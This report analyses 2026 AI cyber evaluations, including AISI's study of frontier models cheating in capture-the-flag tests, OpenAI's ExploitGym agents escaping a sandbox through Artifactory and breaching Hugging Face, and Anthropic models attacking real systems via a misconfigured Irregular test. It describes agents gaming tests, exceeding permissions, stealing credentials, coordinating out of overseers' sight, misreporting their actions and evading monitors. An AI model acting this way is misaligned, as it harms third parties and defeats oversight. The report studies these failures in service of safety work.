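UK AISI and CAISI jointly assessed Kimi K3 in July. On The Last Ones, it got about as far on average as Opus 4.6, which was five months older, and its one complete run came three months after Mythos Preview's first. But on a test of writing exploits for a browser component, Kimi K3 gained full control of the target in none of the 41 tasks, while the leading American models did so in 20 on average. Open-weight models were apparently closer to the frontier at attacking neglected networks than at breaking well-maintained software.

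Kimi K3's safeguards did not stop it from attempting offensive work in these tests. Moonshot has since released the weights under a licence that allows modification, according to TechInformed, so users can try to remove any remaining refusals. CAISI makes the same point in its assessment of GLM-5.2 about any open-weight model that people run on their own machines. Repeated attempts are also cheap. AISI estimated that a full-length range run cost $46 for GLM-5.2 and $1.19 for DeepSeek V4-Pro, another open-weight model, compared with $85 for Opus 4.6.

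Anthropic's head start over its closest competitor was much shorter. GPT-5.5 went on sale sixteen days after Mythos Preview was announced, although with safeguards that Mythos Preview lacked. Many partners had a somewhat longer head start because they had been using Mythos Preview for several weeks before the announcement.

Even a few weeks can help a large software maker. By late April, Mozilla had used Mythos Preview to find and patch 271 vulnerabilities in Firefox, which benefits everyone who installs the updates. A company like the one in The Last Ones gains less, because its weaknesses come mostly from how it runs its own network, and Mozilla and Microsoft can't fix those. After testing Mythos Preview, AISI advised organisations to install security updates regularly, strengthen their access controls and keep comprehensive logs, none of which requires access to the model.

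### The case for wider access

OpenAI draws a different conclusion from the short gap. When it launched trusted access, it argued that defenders should benefit from its models from the outset because many cyber-capable models, including open-weight ones, would soon be widely available. On this view, defenders outside the selected organisations lose some of their time to prepare. OpenAI also said it did not want to decide centrally who may defend themselves. In April it planned to admit thousands of individuals and hundreds of security teams, according to Axios' *OpenAI opens powerful cyber tools to verified users* (2026), while Anthropic had admitted roughly fifty organisations.

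Others shared parts of this view. Lindner worried that smaller companies could not keep up with AI-assisted attacks, and thought that defenders who did not use AI had no chance. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, dismissed Anthropic's promotion of Mythos Preview as "fear-based marketing", but he was not a neutral judge because OpenAI competes with Anthropic.

The argument supports giving defenders access more strongly than it supports selling GPT-5.5 to the general public, since OpenAI could have admitted thousands of verified defenders without a public release. Justifying the public release also required evidence that the safeguards would hold, and that evidence was incomplete. A larger trusted group also gives unauthorised users more ways to gain access. If fifty organisations made a leak nearly inevitable, thousands of individual accounts are unlikely to be safer. OpenAI responded by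 keeping some blocks in place even for vetted users, and by requiring stronger account security from June for individuals using its most permissive models.

Anthropic said in April that it eventually wanted to offer models of this class at scale, once it had safeguards that could block the most dangerous outputs. On 6 October it expanded its Cyber Verification Program, which offers qualifying security professionals three tiers of access with less blocking, and moved the Glasswing partners into one of them. The program closely resembles OpenAI's trusted access system. In April the two companies had differed mainly over whether such safeguards were ready for a model this capable.

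## Prohibited shortcuts in five models' cyber tests

A company can rely on a test score only if it knows how the agent got it. In July 2026 AISI reported that five leading models from OpenAI and Anthropic had all tried to reach the goal by a prohibited route in some of its cyber tests. AISI's *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations* defines cheating as any out-of-scope or explicitly forbidden action that an agent takes to reach the goal by an unintended route. The agents were told to hack the target, but they were not allowed to break into the computer that ran the test.

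Such shortcuts can make a model look more capable than it is. They are also evidence about an agent's propensity to exceed its permissions when doing so would help it finish the task.

### How often the models tried

AISI took the runs from its capture-the-flag tasks and did not prompt any model to cheat. The Next Web's *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated* reports 475 runs per model. The table gives the share of runs in which AISI detected at least one attempt to cheat, with Wilson intervals calculated as before.

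| Model | Runs with an attempt | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 14.1% | 11.3–17.5% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 12.6% | 9.9–15.9% |
| GPT-5.5 | 11.4% | 8.8–14.5% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 9.1% | 6.8–12.0% |
| Claude Mythos Preview | 7.8% | 5.7–10.6% |

The gap between GPT-5.4 and Mythos Preview is too large to be explained by chance, but chance could easily explain the order of the three OpenAI models. The intervals treat every run as independent, so they somewhat understate the uncertainty if AISI gave each model the same task several times, as testers usually do.

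AISI used a language model as a monitor to read the reasoning and actions in each run and flag any cheating. It revised the monitor several times to reduce false alarms, and tested it on examples that people had already identified to estimate how many cases it missed. AISI calls the rates lower bounds because the monitor may have missed some attempts, though any remaining false alarms would raise the rates.

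The rates count attempted shortcuts, whether or not they worked. AISI also reviews transcripts by hand for every capability result it publishes, and to the best of its knowledge no successful shortcut has inflated those results. The scores on The Last Ones should therefore be valid, as long as the reviewers catch any successful shortcuts. Each model had ten runs, so a single missed shortcut would change its success rate by ten percentage points.

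### Which shortcuts, and on which tasks

Agents commonly searched the internet for solutions, attacked systems other than the target, or probed the test software for the answer. Some tried several methods in one run. The Decoder's *Every frontier AI model tested by Britain's safety institute tried to cheat* reports that the OpenAI models mostly attacked other systems and searched the internet, while the Claude models tended to bypass the restrictions of the sandbox, the closed environment in which they ran.

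The model with the lowest rate of prohibited shortcuts is not necessarily the safest, because some shortcuts are more dangerous than others. Looking up a published solution makes a test score unreliable but harms nobody. Attacking the machine that hosts the test is an attempt to get past an access control, and it could do damage on a real network.

Cheating also depends on the task. In late 2025 CAISI searched the logs of its earlier tests for cheating. In one set of 15 tasks, agents had to exploit a known vulnerability, but several models produced the required effect without using it. A few of those tasks had loopholes that more than one model found. In Cybench, a public set of 40 puzzles, CAISI found only four cases of an agent solving a puzzle by looking up the answer. Every model also tried to guess the flag on at least one puzzle, but none of the guesses were correct.

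Shortcuts also account for a larger share of successes on hard tasks. On METR's hardest tasks, 16% of successful runs involved cheating, according to Secure AI Now's *Frontier AI models are already misbehaving*. The share could rise with difficulty even if agents cheated equally often on every task, because honest successes are rarer on hard ones. If shortcuts worked in 5% of runs on every task, they would make up about 6% of successes on a task that agents solve honestly 80% of the time, but 17% on one they solve honestly 25% of the time. However, METR's *June 2026 progress report* (2026) concludes that agents routinely overreached or deceived when they faced hard tasks.

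### A task with no solution

AISI misconfigured one task, which made it impossible to solve. The model being tested kept trying, and it wrote and ran code on an outside service on the open internet in an attempt to get into AISI's evaluation infrastructure, which triggered a security alert. AISI reports that the attempt did no damage and leaked no information, but concedes that it could have succeeded against less secure infrastructure.

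An impossible task is a good test of whether an agent respects its permissions, because the agent can only fail or break the rules. Such a task resembles the invented office task at the battery company, where the agent needs a file but lacks the login for it. At AISI, the access controls stopped the agent, which had shown no sign of stopping on its own. But one accident isn't enough to estimate how often this would happen.

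AISI secured its systems further after the accident. *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (AISI, 2026) reports that by October AISI had also tightened agents' internet access and begun monitoring evaluations in real time, after agents in another test took out-of-scope actions against real people.

### What the models reported when asked

AISI also asked the models whether they had done anything suspicious or prohibited. The models did not reliably report their attempts, and they described the attempts as wrong less than half the time. They often acknowledged an action but said it was allowed. AISI thinks the models may have misunderstood the rules in some of these cases, and it uses the word "cheating" without implying an intent to deceive. CyberScoop's *AI models keep getting caught cheating* describes the models as deceiving their users, which the study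 does not establish.

The models' chain of thought, the reasoning they write out as they work, was not a reliable guide either. Opus 4.7 adjusts how much reasoning it writes for each action, and in 87% of its cheating cases it wrote none, according to The Decoder. GPT-5.6 Sol's reasoning showed no sign of the violation in 40% of cases. But sometimes a model considered whether a step would count as cheating and then took it anyway, which makes misunderstanding a much less plausible explanation for those cases.

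### How shortcuts distort a score

Testers want to know what an agent could do in a real attack. An agent that solves an old puzzle by finding a published solution online may fail against a particular company's network, which has no published solution.

Kouremetis, Dawson and colleagues (2026) at the security company Dreadnode measured how much shortcuts raise scores in *Every Model Cheats*. They gave 22 models 23 Cybench puzzles and a web search tool. With no rule against looking up answers, 78 of the 210 successful runs involved a shortcut. The models passed 41.5% of the puzzles, but only 26.1% without cheating. The worst case was GPT-5.4, which passed ten puzzles but only two without cheating. The researchers describe its score as inflated fivefold.

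Fifteen percentage points probably exaggerates the shortcuts' effect on measured ability. When the researchers added a short rule against looking up or extracting answers, GPT-5.4 solved nine puzzles honestly. Claude Opus 4.8 had passed 19 puzzles without the rule, eight of them honestly. With the rule, it solved 20 honestly, so it could evidently solve most of the puzzles whose answers it had looked up. The researchers ran each model only once per puzzle and rule, and they warn that differences of four puzzles or fewer may be chance, but these changes in honest solutions are larger. With the short rule, models honestly solved 36.0% of the puzzles on average, compared with the original pass rate of 41.5%, so the inflation was nearer six percentage points.

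Test results can overstate a model's ability if shortcuts count as successes and understate it if they count as failures. METR's estimate of GPT-5.6 Sol's time horizon at 50% reliability was about 11 hours when cheating counted as failure and more than 270 hours when it counted as success.

METR also tried discarding the runs with cheating, but this left no data for several of the most informative long tasks. The estimate was then 71 hours, with a 95% interval from 13 to 11,400 hours.

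The estimates are so far apart because of how METR calculates a horizon. As METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains, it runs the agent six times on each task and fits a logistic curve to the results. The curve can be written as

chance of success = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^k),

where t is the time a human expert needs, h is the horizon and k sets how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. When t equals h, the chance is one half.

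Suppose an agent appears to succeed on 80% of four-hour tasks and 70% of 16-hour tasks. Success falls so slowly with task length that the curve does not reach 50% until about 141 hours, far longer than any task in this example. Now suppose that just over a third of the successes on the 16-hour tasks were cheating, so the honest success rate there is 45%. The curve then reaches 50% at about 13 hours, so rescoring a quarter of the 16-hour runs as failures cuts the horizon by a factor of about ten.

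METR regards measurements above 16 hours as unreliable with its current tasks, and it considers none of the three figures for GPT-5.6 Sol robust. It still concluded that the model was not far ahead of others at software and research work, based on the long-term trend in AI capabilities and on other benchmark scores that OpenAI supplied. The cheating therefore made METR, an outside tester, more dependent on the developer's evidence. OpenAI also had to approve METR's post before publication, though METR says it changed no conclusions as a result.

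Checking for shortcuts also takes time. METR has several people review suspicious runs before it finalizes their scores, and its evaluations typically take at least one to two weeks. AISI warns that testers under pressure to move quickly may not complete the necessary checks.

### What shortcuts reveal about permission

A shortcut can invalidate a score without showing that the agent disregarded the rules. In the first part of the Dreadnode study, the agents had a search tool and no instruction against looking up answers. AISI's tasks all had a defined scope and rules, so its rates are better evidence of how agents treat limits on what they are permitted to do.

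In the Dreadnode study, agents attempted to cheat in 33.0% of runs without a rule against it, 18.6% with a short rule and 8.5% with a longer one. The longer rule also told the agents that the test was monitored and that cheating meant automatic failure, so they may have cheated less because they understood the rule better or because the shortcut was no longer worthwhile. In seven cases, an agent referred to the longer rule in its reasoning and then broke it. Kouremetis and colleagues also found that agents searched the web much less under the longer rule but probed the test's own systems slightly more often. They recommend technical barriers as well as instructions.

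The rates also depend on the test. With the short rule, Opus 4.7 attempted to cheat on five of Dreadnode's 23 puzzles and GPT-5.5 on two. These numbers are small, but they reverse the models' order in AISI's results. METR detected more cheating by GPT-5.6 Sol than by any other public model it had tested with the same scaffolding, but GPT-5.4 had a slightly higher rate than Sol in AISI's tests. A company that cites a cheating rate as evidence of restraint should therefore say which tasks and instructions produced it.

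AISI found no clear link between a model's capability and how often it attempted to cheat. Five models from two companies are weak evidence for this, but Kouremetis and colleagues found no systematic relationship among their 22 models either. AISI thinks the details of training, including training meant to align the model with its developer's intentions, substantially influence how often a model attempts to cheat.

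Capability probably affects whether an attempt to cheat works more than how often models try. In its 2025 logs, CAISI found that the only models to solve Cybench puzzles by looking up the answers were OpenAI's o3 and GPT-5, which were among the newer and more capable models it had tested. A more capable model could therefore do more damage than its predecessor even if it cheats no more often, especially if it targets the systems around the test. AISI considers training models not to cheat a more fundamental solution, but doubts it will be easy, since others had reported such behaviour in leading models more than a year earlier.

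## OpenAI's models and the Hugging Face incident

In July 2026, agents in an OpenAI cyber test got past the test's controls, reached the public internet and broke into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models and datasets. Like the agents in AISI's study, they were trying to cheat on the test, but this time they entered another company's live systems.

### What ExploitGym measures

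The test was ExploitGym, a benchmark of 898 tasks built from real vulnerabilities in ordinary programs, a browser component and the Linux operating system. The agent gets a vulnerable program, a description of the flaw and an input that triggers it, and must turn the flaw into a working attack and retrieve a flag it could not otherwise read (Wang, Schiller and colleagues, *ExploitGym*, 2026). With a two-hour limit per task, Claude Mythos Preview succeeded on 157 tasks and GPT-5.5 on 120.

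In the published version of the benchmark, a second AI agent reads the record of the run and checks that the attack used the given vulnerability, so the right flag alone isn't enough. OpenAI likewise instructed agents to use only that vulnerability.

An agent that gets the answers from Hugging Face defeats the purpose of the test, because its score no longer shows whether it can turn a flaw into an attack. The agent also exceeds its authorization. OpenAI could allow agents to attack its own test machines, but only Hugging Face could allow an attack on Hugging Face. Some of the credentials the agents used were publicly exposed, as was the administrator's password in the battery company's shared folder, but exposure does not give an agent permission to use a credential.

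### How the isolation failed

OpenAI switched off its cyber classifiers and ran ExploitGym in sandboxes without direct internet access. The agents could still install software through Artifactory, a third-party program that OpenAI hosted internally to download and store packages from the internet. Artifactory therefore connected the agents indirectly to the internet and to one another.

Agents had been misusing that connection for two months, according to OpenAI's technical report of 26 August. In May, an agent in training left a note in Artifactory asking others for a missing file. Other agents found the note and began leaving their own. By 26 May, agents were using Artifactory to reach the internet. In late June, agents in an ExploitGym run gained administrator rights over Artifactory, and on 4 July their traffic brought it down. OpenAI rebuilt it, blocked the route to administrator rights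 and resumed its cyber tests on 7 July.

The table shows what happened next, combining both companies' accounts.

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| 8 July | Agents regain internet access and set up a new message board. |
| 9 July | Agents take over an application run by a customer of Modal, a cloud company, and later use it as a base. |
| 10 July | An agent finds 14 working Hugging Face user credentials in a public dataset and shares them. |
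| 11 July | Agents obtain further credentials from Hugging Face's live servers and start running commands there. |
| 12 July | Agents gain administrator-level access to several groups of servers and download a private benchmark file. |
| 13 July | Agents download private source code before Hugging Face cuts them off. |
| 16 July | Hugging Face discloses the intrusion without knowing whose agents were responsible. |
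| 19 July | A security alert leads OpenAI to stop the test. |
| 20 July | OpenAI and Hugging Face connect their investigations. |
| 21 July | OpenAI announces that its models were responsible. |

Several access controls failed in turn. Agents used previously unknown flaws in Artifactory to get around OpenAI's network restrictions, then combined the exposed credentials with unknown flaws in Hugging Face's software. Once they could run commands on one Hugging Face server, they needed less than 13 hours to gain administrator-level access to several groups of servers.

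### The models and what they reached

In its first statement, OpenAI (2026) named GPT-5.6 Sol and "an even more capable pre-release model". It later described the second model as a research prototype it had never intended to release. OpenAI also commissioned an outside investigation from METR and Redwood Research, another AI research organisation. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) estimates that about 1,200 agents used the message board and 700 joined the attack. The prototype powered about 95% of the agents involved and GPT-5.6 Sol about 5%. These shares partly reflect how many agents OpenAI ran with each model, so they don't show which model was more inclined to break the rules. GPT-5.6 Sol agents reproduced one of the attacks on Hugging Face's servers and copied private evaluation data into a public dataset.

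The agents read little customer data. According to Hugging Face's timeline, quoted in Schneier on Security's *More on the OpenAI Agent’s Attack on Hugging Face* (2026), they accessed five customer datasets, all apparently related to ExploitGym or a similar benchmark, and some records of search queries. Hugging Face found no changes to its public models or datasets.

But the agents could have reached far more. OpenAI's technical report lists commands run on 41 servers, four downloaded code repositories, and credentials for Hugging Face's cloud accounts, private network and internal messaging. Agents also modified a private code repository, though the change never reached Hugging Face's live systems. *Hugging Face drops in-depth hack report, while OpenAI gives us 7 bullets* (Forlini, 2026) cites a Hugging Face employee who said the agent issued every destructive cloud command in a mode that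 only simulated its effect. The agents' own choices therefore partly limited the damage.

OpenAI found that its agents had also used exposed credentials to enter four accounts on other services during the incident. It saw no evidence of wider harm to those services.

### Who noticed, and when

Hugging Face noticed the intrusion first. According to its *Security incident disclosure* (2026), the attack was flagged by its monitoring system, which uses a language model to sort security signals. The first leak from its servers came early on Saturday 11 July, and the last agent action that Hugging Face recovered came about two and a half days later. The company has since changed its alerts so that a serious signal reaches staff within minutes on any day of the week, which suggests that the weekend slowed its response.

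Hugging Face's investigators then asked commercial AI models to analyse the attack records, but the models' cyber safeguards blocked the requests. Forlini identifies these models as Anthropic's Opus and Fable. Hugging Face switched to GLM-5.2, an open-weight model that it could run itself. The attacking agents, by contrast, had been running with reduced safeguards.

OpenAI took a week longer to realise what had happened. On 17 July, as a worried customer, it asked Hugging Face whether the breach had affected OpenAI's data. Two days later an alert about its own systems led it to the ExploitGym agents. *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack* (Willison, 2026) draws on an OpenAI talk to describe how the company connected the agents to the breach. OpenAI asked Hugging Face to revoke some credentials it had found in the agents' files, and learned that Hugging Face had already revoked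 them because the attacker had used them.

OpenAI's first statement said that its security team had discovered the activity internally. This was true of the agents' activity on OpenAI's network, but some readers thought the statement also covered the attack on Hugging Face. Fortune (2026), for example, reported that OpenAI had detected that attack.

OpenAI began stopping the ExploitGym runs about five and a half hours after the alert on 19 July. Meanwhile, agents gained administrator control of one of OpenAI's own research clusters. Some of the agents active that day ran on another unreleased model, from the same family as GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI's next major model.

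### Why the agents did it

OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) gives four causes: the models cheated, persisted with tasks that seemed impossible, communicated without permission and adopted goals from one another. Before the incident, 198 of the benchmark's 898 tasks had never been solved by any OpenAI model. These tasks made up 22% of the benchmark but 93% of the tasks discussed on the message board. OpenAI also found that training had rewarded similar behaviour. One agent had to recreate a piece of software without seeing the original. It broke into where the original was stored, copied it and received a high reward.

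Both companies initially said that the agents were trying to steal the test solutions. Wijk and colleagues conclude that the agents were trying more to learn how the scoring program worked than to steal the solutions. Within hours of setting up the message board, the agents had worked out how to generate the correct flags. But they had read the ExploitGym paper and expected the second check to catch them, so they looked on Hugging Face for clues on how to pass it.

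OpenAI's version of the test did not include that check. The agents could have submitted the flags they had generated, so they gained nothing from the intrusion. The missing check was also a flaw in OpenAI's measurement, because its scorer would have counted a generated flag as a success even if the agent had never left the sandbox.

AISI had suspected that its models sometimes misunderstood the rules, but many of the agents in OpenAI's test recognised that they were breaking them. One reasoned that it should not do "unauthorized real infrastructure harm", then went ahead after another agent posted "GO". Some refused to take part, and one called the attack "clearly unethical". But of 533 agents that had been on the message board for at least four hours when the attack began, more than 90% joined in.

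Wijk and colleagues had unusually good evidence, including about 1,300 transcripts with the agents' written reasoning. The transcripts were so long that the investigators relied on GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the models under investigation, to read most of them. They could not rule out that it had misled them. The agents had also altered small parts of some transcripts. OpenAI chose the period the investigators examined and could remove non-public information from their report, though they say the report discloses any removal that was important to their conclusions.

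### What the attack adds to the range results

AISI's published scores came mostly from networks without active defenders. Hugging Face had staff and software watching for intruders, but the agents still gained administrator-level access before the company shut them out. OpenAI concluded that the abilities its models had shown on AISI's ranges also applied in the real world.

The attack is not directly comparable with a range score, however, because hundreds of agents shared discoveries, and some gave up their own tasks to run experiments for the rest. Wijk and colleagues think that a single agent of similar ability probably could not have reached several of the group's milestones, even with a very long run. Testing one agent at a time can therefore underestimate what a model can do when many copies cooperate.

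### What OpenAI changed

OpenAI removed Artifactory from its research sandboxes and disabled ExploitGym. By 25 July it had stopped all training and use of the prototype. It now requires high-risk tests to run in virtual machines behind two separate layers of network controls, so that a single flaw should not let an agent out. It also prohibits indirect connections to the internet in these tests, since blocking only direct ones had failed.

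OpenAI had not been running its chain-of-thought monitors on these tests. It now requires them for all training and evaluation in which models at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol use tools. For the most severe alerts, staff should pause the activity unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the alert is false. OpenAI is also training models to stop and report when a task is broken. It temporarily paused one stage of training for its latest models, and its largest planned run of that stage was still on hold in late August.

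According to OpenAI, the new monitoring would have alerted its security team more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face. However, OpenAI had used its knowledge of what the agents did to improve the monitors it used in the investigation, so they may be less good at detecting new kinds of behaviour.

In another experiment, agents attacked systems outside the test over a hundred times less often when OpenAI added the instructions and software it uses in its public products. This suggests that the same model can be much safer in a product than in a test. But a hundredfold reduction would still leave about seven of the 700 attackers, and in July one agent's discovery was soon available to hundreds of other agents.

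### Criticism of the isolation

Jason Keirstead, chief technology officer of the security company LangGuard AI, told The Stack that giving sandboxed agents access to such a proxy was "entirely unnecessary". OpenAI explained in its technical report that some tasks needed software packages, and that a proxy seemed safer than letting agents contact public sources directly. But needing packages does not necessarily justify a live internet connection, because OpenAI could probably have copied many of the packages in advance for a fixed set of tasks. OpenAI now accepts that its restrictions were insufficient.

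OpenAI's failure to act on early warnings is harder to defend. An internal team saw the message board and forbidden internet access in late May. On 27 June, staff traced a security alert to ExploitGym agents that were using Artifactory to communicate and move through the network, but advised that the run did not need to be stopped. OpenAI says the leaders who handled the July outage did not know about the message board. At least two groups of employees did, so the failure was partly due to poor internal communication. OpenAI concedes that it should have responded sooner to some of the signs. The Stack also cites a Financial Times report that OpenAI had been warned its approach to training could lead to such an incident.

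The security expert Bruce Schneier wondered why prosecutors weren't charging OpenAI under the US computer crime law, and compared the attack to the Morris worm, a 1988 experiment that spread out of control. Hugging Face's chief executive, Clément Delangue, saw "no malicious intent" on OpenAI's part, according to The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say*. TechSpot's *OpenAI faces Senate probe over Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that Senator Josh Hawley opened an inquiry in September and sent OpenAI's chief executive 16 questions.

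### Was it a loss of control?

Fortune's 21 July headline that the models had "escaped control" was partly accurate. The agents got past OpenAI's network controls and attacked Hugging Face without any human telling them to. But the models kept running on OpenAI's computers, with only their commands and data travelling outside, and OpenAI was able to stop the runs once its staff decided to. It failed to exercise control for most of the incident because it did not know what its agents were doing.

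OpenAI called the incident a "warning shot" that showed loss-of-control incidents were now possible. According to its *The Hugging Face incident and other third-party impact from misaligned models*, OpenAI at first treated the breach mainly as a security problem but came to see it as a result of misaligned behaviour on hard tasks. The two descriptions call for different remedies, because better isolation would have kept these agents away from Hugging Face but would not have made them less likely to attack it if they could reach it.

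## Irregular's misconfigured tests and the use of real credentials

OpenAI's agents had to break through access controls to reach Hugging Face. In tests built by the contractor Irregular, models from at least three companies reached the internet through a connection accidentally left open, then broke into real systems. Anthropic first said its models had mistaken the internet for part of the simulation, but largely withdrew that explanation six weeks later.

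### A fictional name and a real domain

Irregular designed one of its tests around a malicious employee who wants data from a company's live production database. According to Irregular's *Addressing Recent Incidents*, its engineers invented a name for the company but missed a little-known real domain that matched it. The agent's instructions gave the target's name and addresses on Irregular's internal network, but the test environment was also connected to the internet, so an agent that searched for the company by name could find the wrong one.

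OpenAI (2026) reports that this happened to one of its models, which OpenAI had told there was no internet access. The model mistook the real website for its target, got in through a basic vulnerability, then found and used credentials to operate the site. Irregular also describes a model that went to another site with a similar name and obtained publicly posted credentials. Irregular doesn't name the model's developer, so these may not be the credentials OpenAI describes.

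Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7 attacked the same domain in four runs. On 6 August, Meta confirmed that one of its models was involved in a similar incident, according to Fortune (2026). An Irregular spokesperson called it the "exact same evaluation-environment issue" in a Reuters report carried by The News.

Irregular says such incidents occur in fewer than one in 10,000 advanced simulations, usually after hundreds of turns. But it runs thousands of simulations before a model's release, typically within 48 to 72 hours. At a rate of one in 10,000, a round of 5,000 simulations would have about a 39% chance of at least one incident. Reviewers could easily miss something so rare, especially in records already full of attacks.

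### Anthropic's four incidents

Anthropic began reviewing its old test records on 23 July, after OpenAI disclosed the attack on Hugging Face. It stopped all its cyber evaluations that day and had found three incidents by 24 July. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026), published on 30 July, names Irregular as the partner that supplied the test environment. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) added a fourth incident in September.

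All four incidents took place in capture-the-flag tasks with the cyber safeguards off. Anthropic told the models that they had no internet access, but did not tell them which systems were in scope. Each run lasted about 10 to 34 hours.

| Model | What it did outside the test | How it described the target | How the run ended |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6, early checkpoint | Used a password it found to gain administrator access to a third party's machine, then collected more credentials | Part of the exercise | It used up its token budget |
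| Claude Opus 4.7, worst of four runs | Entered a real company's web application, downloaded user records and deleted an account | Real, but part of the exercise | The application stopped responding |
| Claude Mythos 5 | Published a malicious software package, then used leaked credentials to enter a security company's live database | Simulated | The session timed out |
| Internal research model | Broke into a third party's system and downloaded files | Simulated, until it recognised a real company | It stopped the attack |

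Mythos 5 affected the most systems. It tried to get into its fictional target by publishing a malicious package on PyPI, the public repository from which most Python software is installed. It spent most of the run trying to open an account there, and at one point looked for cryptocurrency to pay for a phone number. PyPI's security systems removed the package in less than an hour, but 15 systems had already downloaded and run it. Anthropic believes that all 15 belonged to security companies that install new packages to check them for malware. One company's scanner leaked the credentials that Mythos 5 then used.

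In the other three incidents, the agents looked elsewhere after failing to reach the flag. Opus 4.7 had taken about 1,800 actions against the intended target without success. The research model's target shut down automatically after 24 hours. Opus 4.6 accidentally made its target unreachable and tried to abandon the task, but a fault in Anthropic's software stopped the command from working. It tried to quit seven more times. AISI's agent, by contrast, showed no sign of stopping when it faced an impossible task.

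### The search for further incidents

Anthropic's July review covered 141,006 runs, but it missed a set of transcripts in which the models also had internet access. Anthropic found the Opus 4.6 incident from January while gathering transcripts for METR in August. It then widened the search to about 481 million transcripts, including records from training and from tests unrelated to cybersecurity. A first scan for signs of internet access flagged 9.2 million transcripts (about 2%), which Claude then read more closely. Claude found the four known incidents again and no others as severe.

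The result makes it unlikely that many similar incidents remain in those records, though recovering four known cases is only a small test of the search. Using Claude to read the records is another weakness. One of Anthropic's existing monitors, also based on Claude, flagged only about 1% of the actions in the Mythos 5 run. It flagged about half after Anthropic removed the written reasoning, in which the model repeatedly claimed to be in a simulation.

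Outsiders had little chance of finding the incidents first. By 30 July Anthropic had reached two of the three organisations affected by the first three incidents, and neither had noticed the intrusion. But the malicious package left a public trace, and Hakan (2026) reports in *Edition 14* that someone outside Anthropic correctly identified the package.

METR has since agreed with Anthropic to investigate all four incidents. The agreement initially runs for eight weeks. It gives METR access to transcripts from outside the period of the incidents, whereas OpenAI chose the period its outside investigators examined. Anthropic's employees may also share confidential information with METR.

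### Did the models mistake the internet for a simulation?

In July, Anthropic considered the incidents closer to an operational failure than an alignment failure. It argued that the models had good reason to think the systems they found were simulated, because Anthropic had told them so and ranges often contain realistic details.

The transcripts offer some support for this. Mythos 5 repeatedly called its surroundings a simulation, and Anthropic found no evidence that the model was explicitly aware of being dishonest. Anthropic also reran the model from points before it published the package, changing the information it received. When Anthropic added one line stating that a host was live on the public internet, Mythos 5 never uploaded the package by its original route. In 22% of those reruns, it looked for a simulated place to publish instead.

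But the explanation doesn't fit two of the four incidents. Opus 4.7 wrote that it was on a real website with real users. When Anthropic interrupted copies of the run with questions, the model said 89% of the time that the company was real and 75% of the time that it was authorized to enter. It apparently assumed that the company had agreed to take part, because the site was reachable and had the right name. The Opus 4.6 checkpoint never described its environment as simulated either. It assumed that other people's machines were part of the exercise and never questioned whether it had permission to attack them. Both models were wrong about their permissions, regardless of how they interpreted the prompt.

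Mythos 5 is harder to judge. Anthropic showed separate copies of the model each piece of evidence from the run on its own, and they judged 79% of it to come from real systems. During the run, the model clearly identified such evidence as real after only 1 in 100 of its actions. Anthropic takes the difference as a sign of bias, but the comparison probably exaggerates that bias. The copies were answering a direct question and lacked the earlier context, including the statement that there was no internet access. That statement gave the model a legitimate reason to interpret ambiguous evidence differently.

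That reason should have weakened as the evidence built up, but Mythos 5 became less likely to acknowledge that its actions might affect real systems. Anthropic paused the run at many points and asked the model about this possibility. Shortly after the model settled on its plan, it acknowledged the possibility in up to 88% of answers. The share fell to about 15% by action 250 and was close to zero by the time the model published the package, around action 1,400.

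The reruns are better evidence because they show what the model did as well as what it said. Just before Mythos 5 committed to its plan, Anthropic added signs that the internet was real. The model then acknowledged that the target might be real in about 88% of reruns, up from 11%, but it still acted outside the sandbox in about 45% of them, roughly as often as before. If the model had attacked because it believed it was in a simulation, weakening that belief should have made the attack less common. Only an unambiguous statement stopped the upload, so strong evidence that a system was real would not have protected its owner.

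Mythos 5 also defended its conclusion when challenged. In one exchange it put the chance that its target was real at 5%, then lowered the estimate to 1–2% or less when asked why it was going ahead anyway. When the model had admitted some chance of real harm, the same challenge led it to claim certainty 56% of the time and to stop or limit its actions only 7% of the time. Tools for interpreting the model's internal activity gave weak hints that it had doubts it did not write down, but Anthropic considers these hints inconclusive on their own.

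The research model fits the July explanation best. It spent about 50,000 tokens testing whether the internet was real and found apparent evidence on both sides. It also seems to have been biased, because separate copies judged 66% of the evidence to be real, while the model itself had judged only 31% to be. But when Anthropic inserted into its reasoning a statement that the company it was attacking was real, the model stopped the attack in every rerun.

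Without that statement, the research model might well have continued. Anthropic reran it from the moment it recognised the real company, and it stopped within ten actions in 5.5% of reruns. If that chance stayed constant and each decision were independent, the model would have needed about 120 more actions to reach a 50% chance of having stopped. If the decisions were closely linked, it might never have stopped. In July Anthropic cited the model's decision to stop as a reason for cautious optimism about newer models, but the reruns suggest that the decision was more a matter of luck.

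In September, Anthropic conceded that it had drawn overly strong conclusions about Claude's beliefs from Claude's own statements. It now attributes the incidents to biased reasoning, in which a model interprets evidence in ways that justify continuing, and to recklessness in pursuit of a task. It still thinks that proper isolation would have prevented the incidents.

Irregular's account is closer to Anthropic's original explanation. Irregular also maintains that the shared-name incident shows nothing particularly notable about any model's capabilities or behaviour. This is plausible for capabilities, because the site was badly protected and most leading models could have broken in. It is less convincing for behaviour, because Opus 4.7 continued its attack on a site that it described as real.

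### What this means for agents with real permissions

A system's owner suffers the same damage whether an agent was mistaken or reckless, but the remedies differ. Clearer information should help an agent that is confused about where it is, but it will do less for one that can recognise a probable danger and carry on anyway.

Opus 4.7's mistake is the most relevant to ordinary work, because an agent can make it without thinking it is in a simulation. Opus 4.7 treated a website as permitted because the site was reachable, and an agent at the battery company might treat the password in the shared folder the same way.

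The model acted against the real site less often when it had clear information that this was not permitted. It did so in about 69% of unmodified reruns. Evidence that the site belonged to an established business barely changed this rate, but a notice on the site forbidding access reduced it to 23%, and nearly all of the remaining activity was reading rather than altering anything. An explicit prohibition in a message from the operator stopped the activity completely.

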